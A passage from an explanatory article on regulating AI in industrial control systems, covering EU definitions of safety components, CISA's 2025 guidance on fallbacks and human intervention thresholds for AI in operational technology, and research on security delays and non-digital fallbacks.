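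The regulation also redefines "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under an explanatory recital, systems used solely for performance optimisation or automation have no safety *function*. A policy that only schedules pumping for when electricity is cheap therefore has no safety function, but it could still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Independent protection layers would help an operator argue that such a failure would not endanger anyone.

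A barrier filter has a safety function, but the Act covers it only if it is an AI system. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, which probably describes the tank's one-line cap. A filter whose h is a neural network probably counts as AI. A filter that solves a quadratic program is harder to classify, because the 2026 regulation's new list of technology codes includes AI systems "based on search and optimisation". The high-risk requirements do not prescribe a barrier function or any other type of filter.

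Machinery is handled separately. The European Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Guidance for operators

Official guidance is more specific about fallbacks, but it is voluntary. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies from seven countries, covers AI in the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It advises operators to set safe operating bounds and thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation, plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its possible failures to their existing safety procedures. It also advises them to test the AI outside production before deploying it, including with hardware in the loop. The guidance warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that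 infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards mostly suit office computer systems.

CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. But nobody can approve each action of an inverter that responds in hundredths of a second. For AI that acts directly on a process, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state as triggers for bringing in a person. The tank's alarm at 4.85 metres is such a threshold. CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run the equipment manually, which would weaken the fallback.

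Security measures can interfere with a filter. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* reports on George Mason University research into 292 US policy documents from 2000 to 2025. The researchers describe cases where setting up encrypted connections added too much delay for safety loops with time limits under 100 milliseconds. A filter designed without accounting for that delay would send its corrections too late.

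They also found only eight duties concerning the recovery of systems that control physical processes, and seven of these only required the operator to notify the government of a failure. The study counted requirements in documents, many of them about defence, and did not measure what operators do. The researchers propose mandatory non-digital fallbacks, such as mechanical interlocks and analogue governors, which can keep the system in a safe state after an attacker has taken over the computers.
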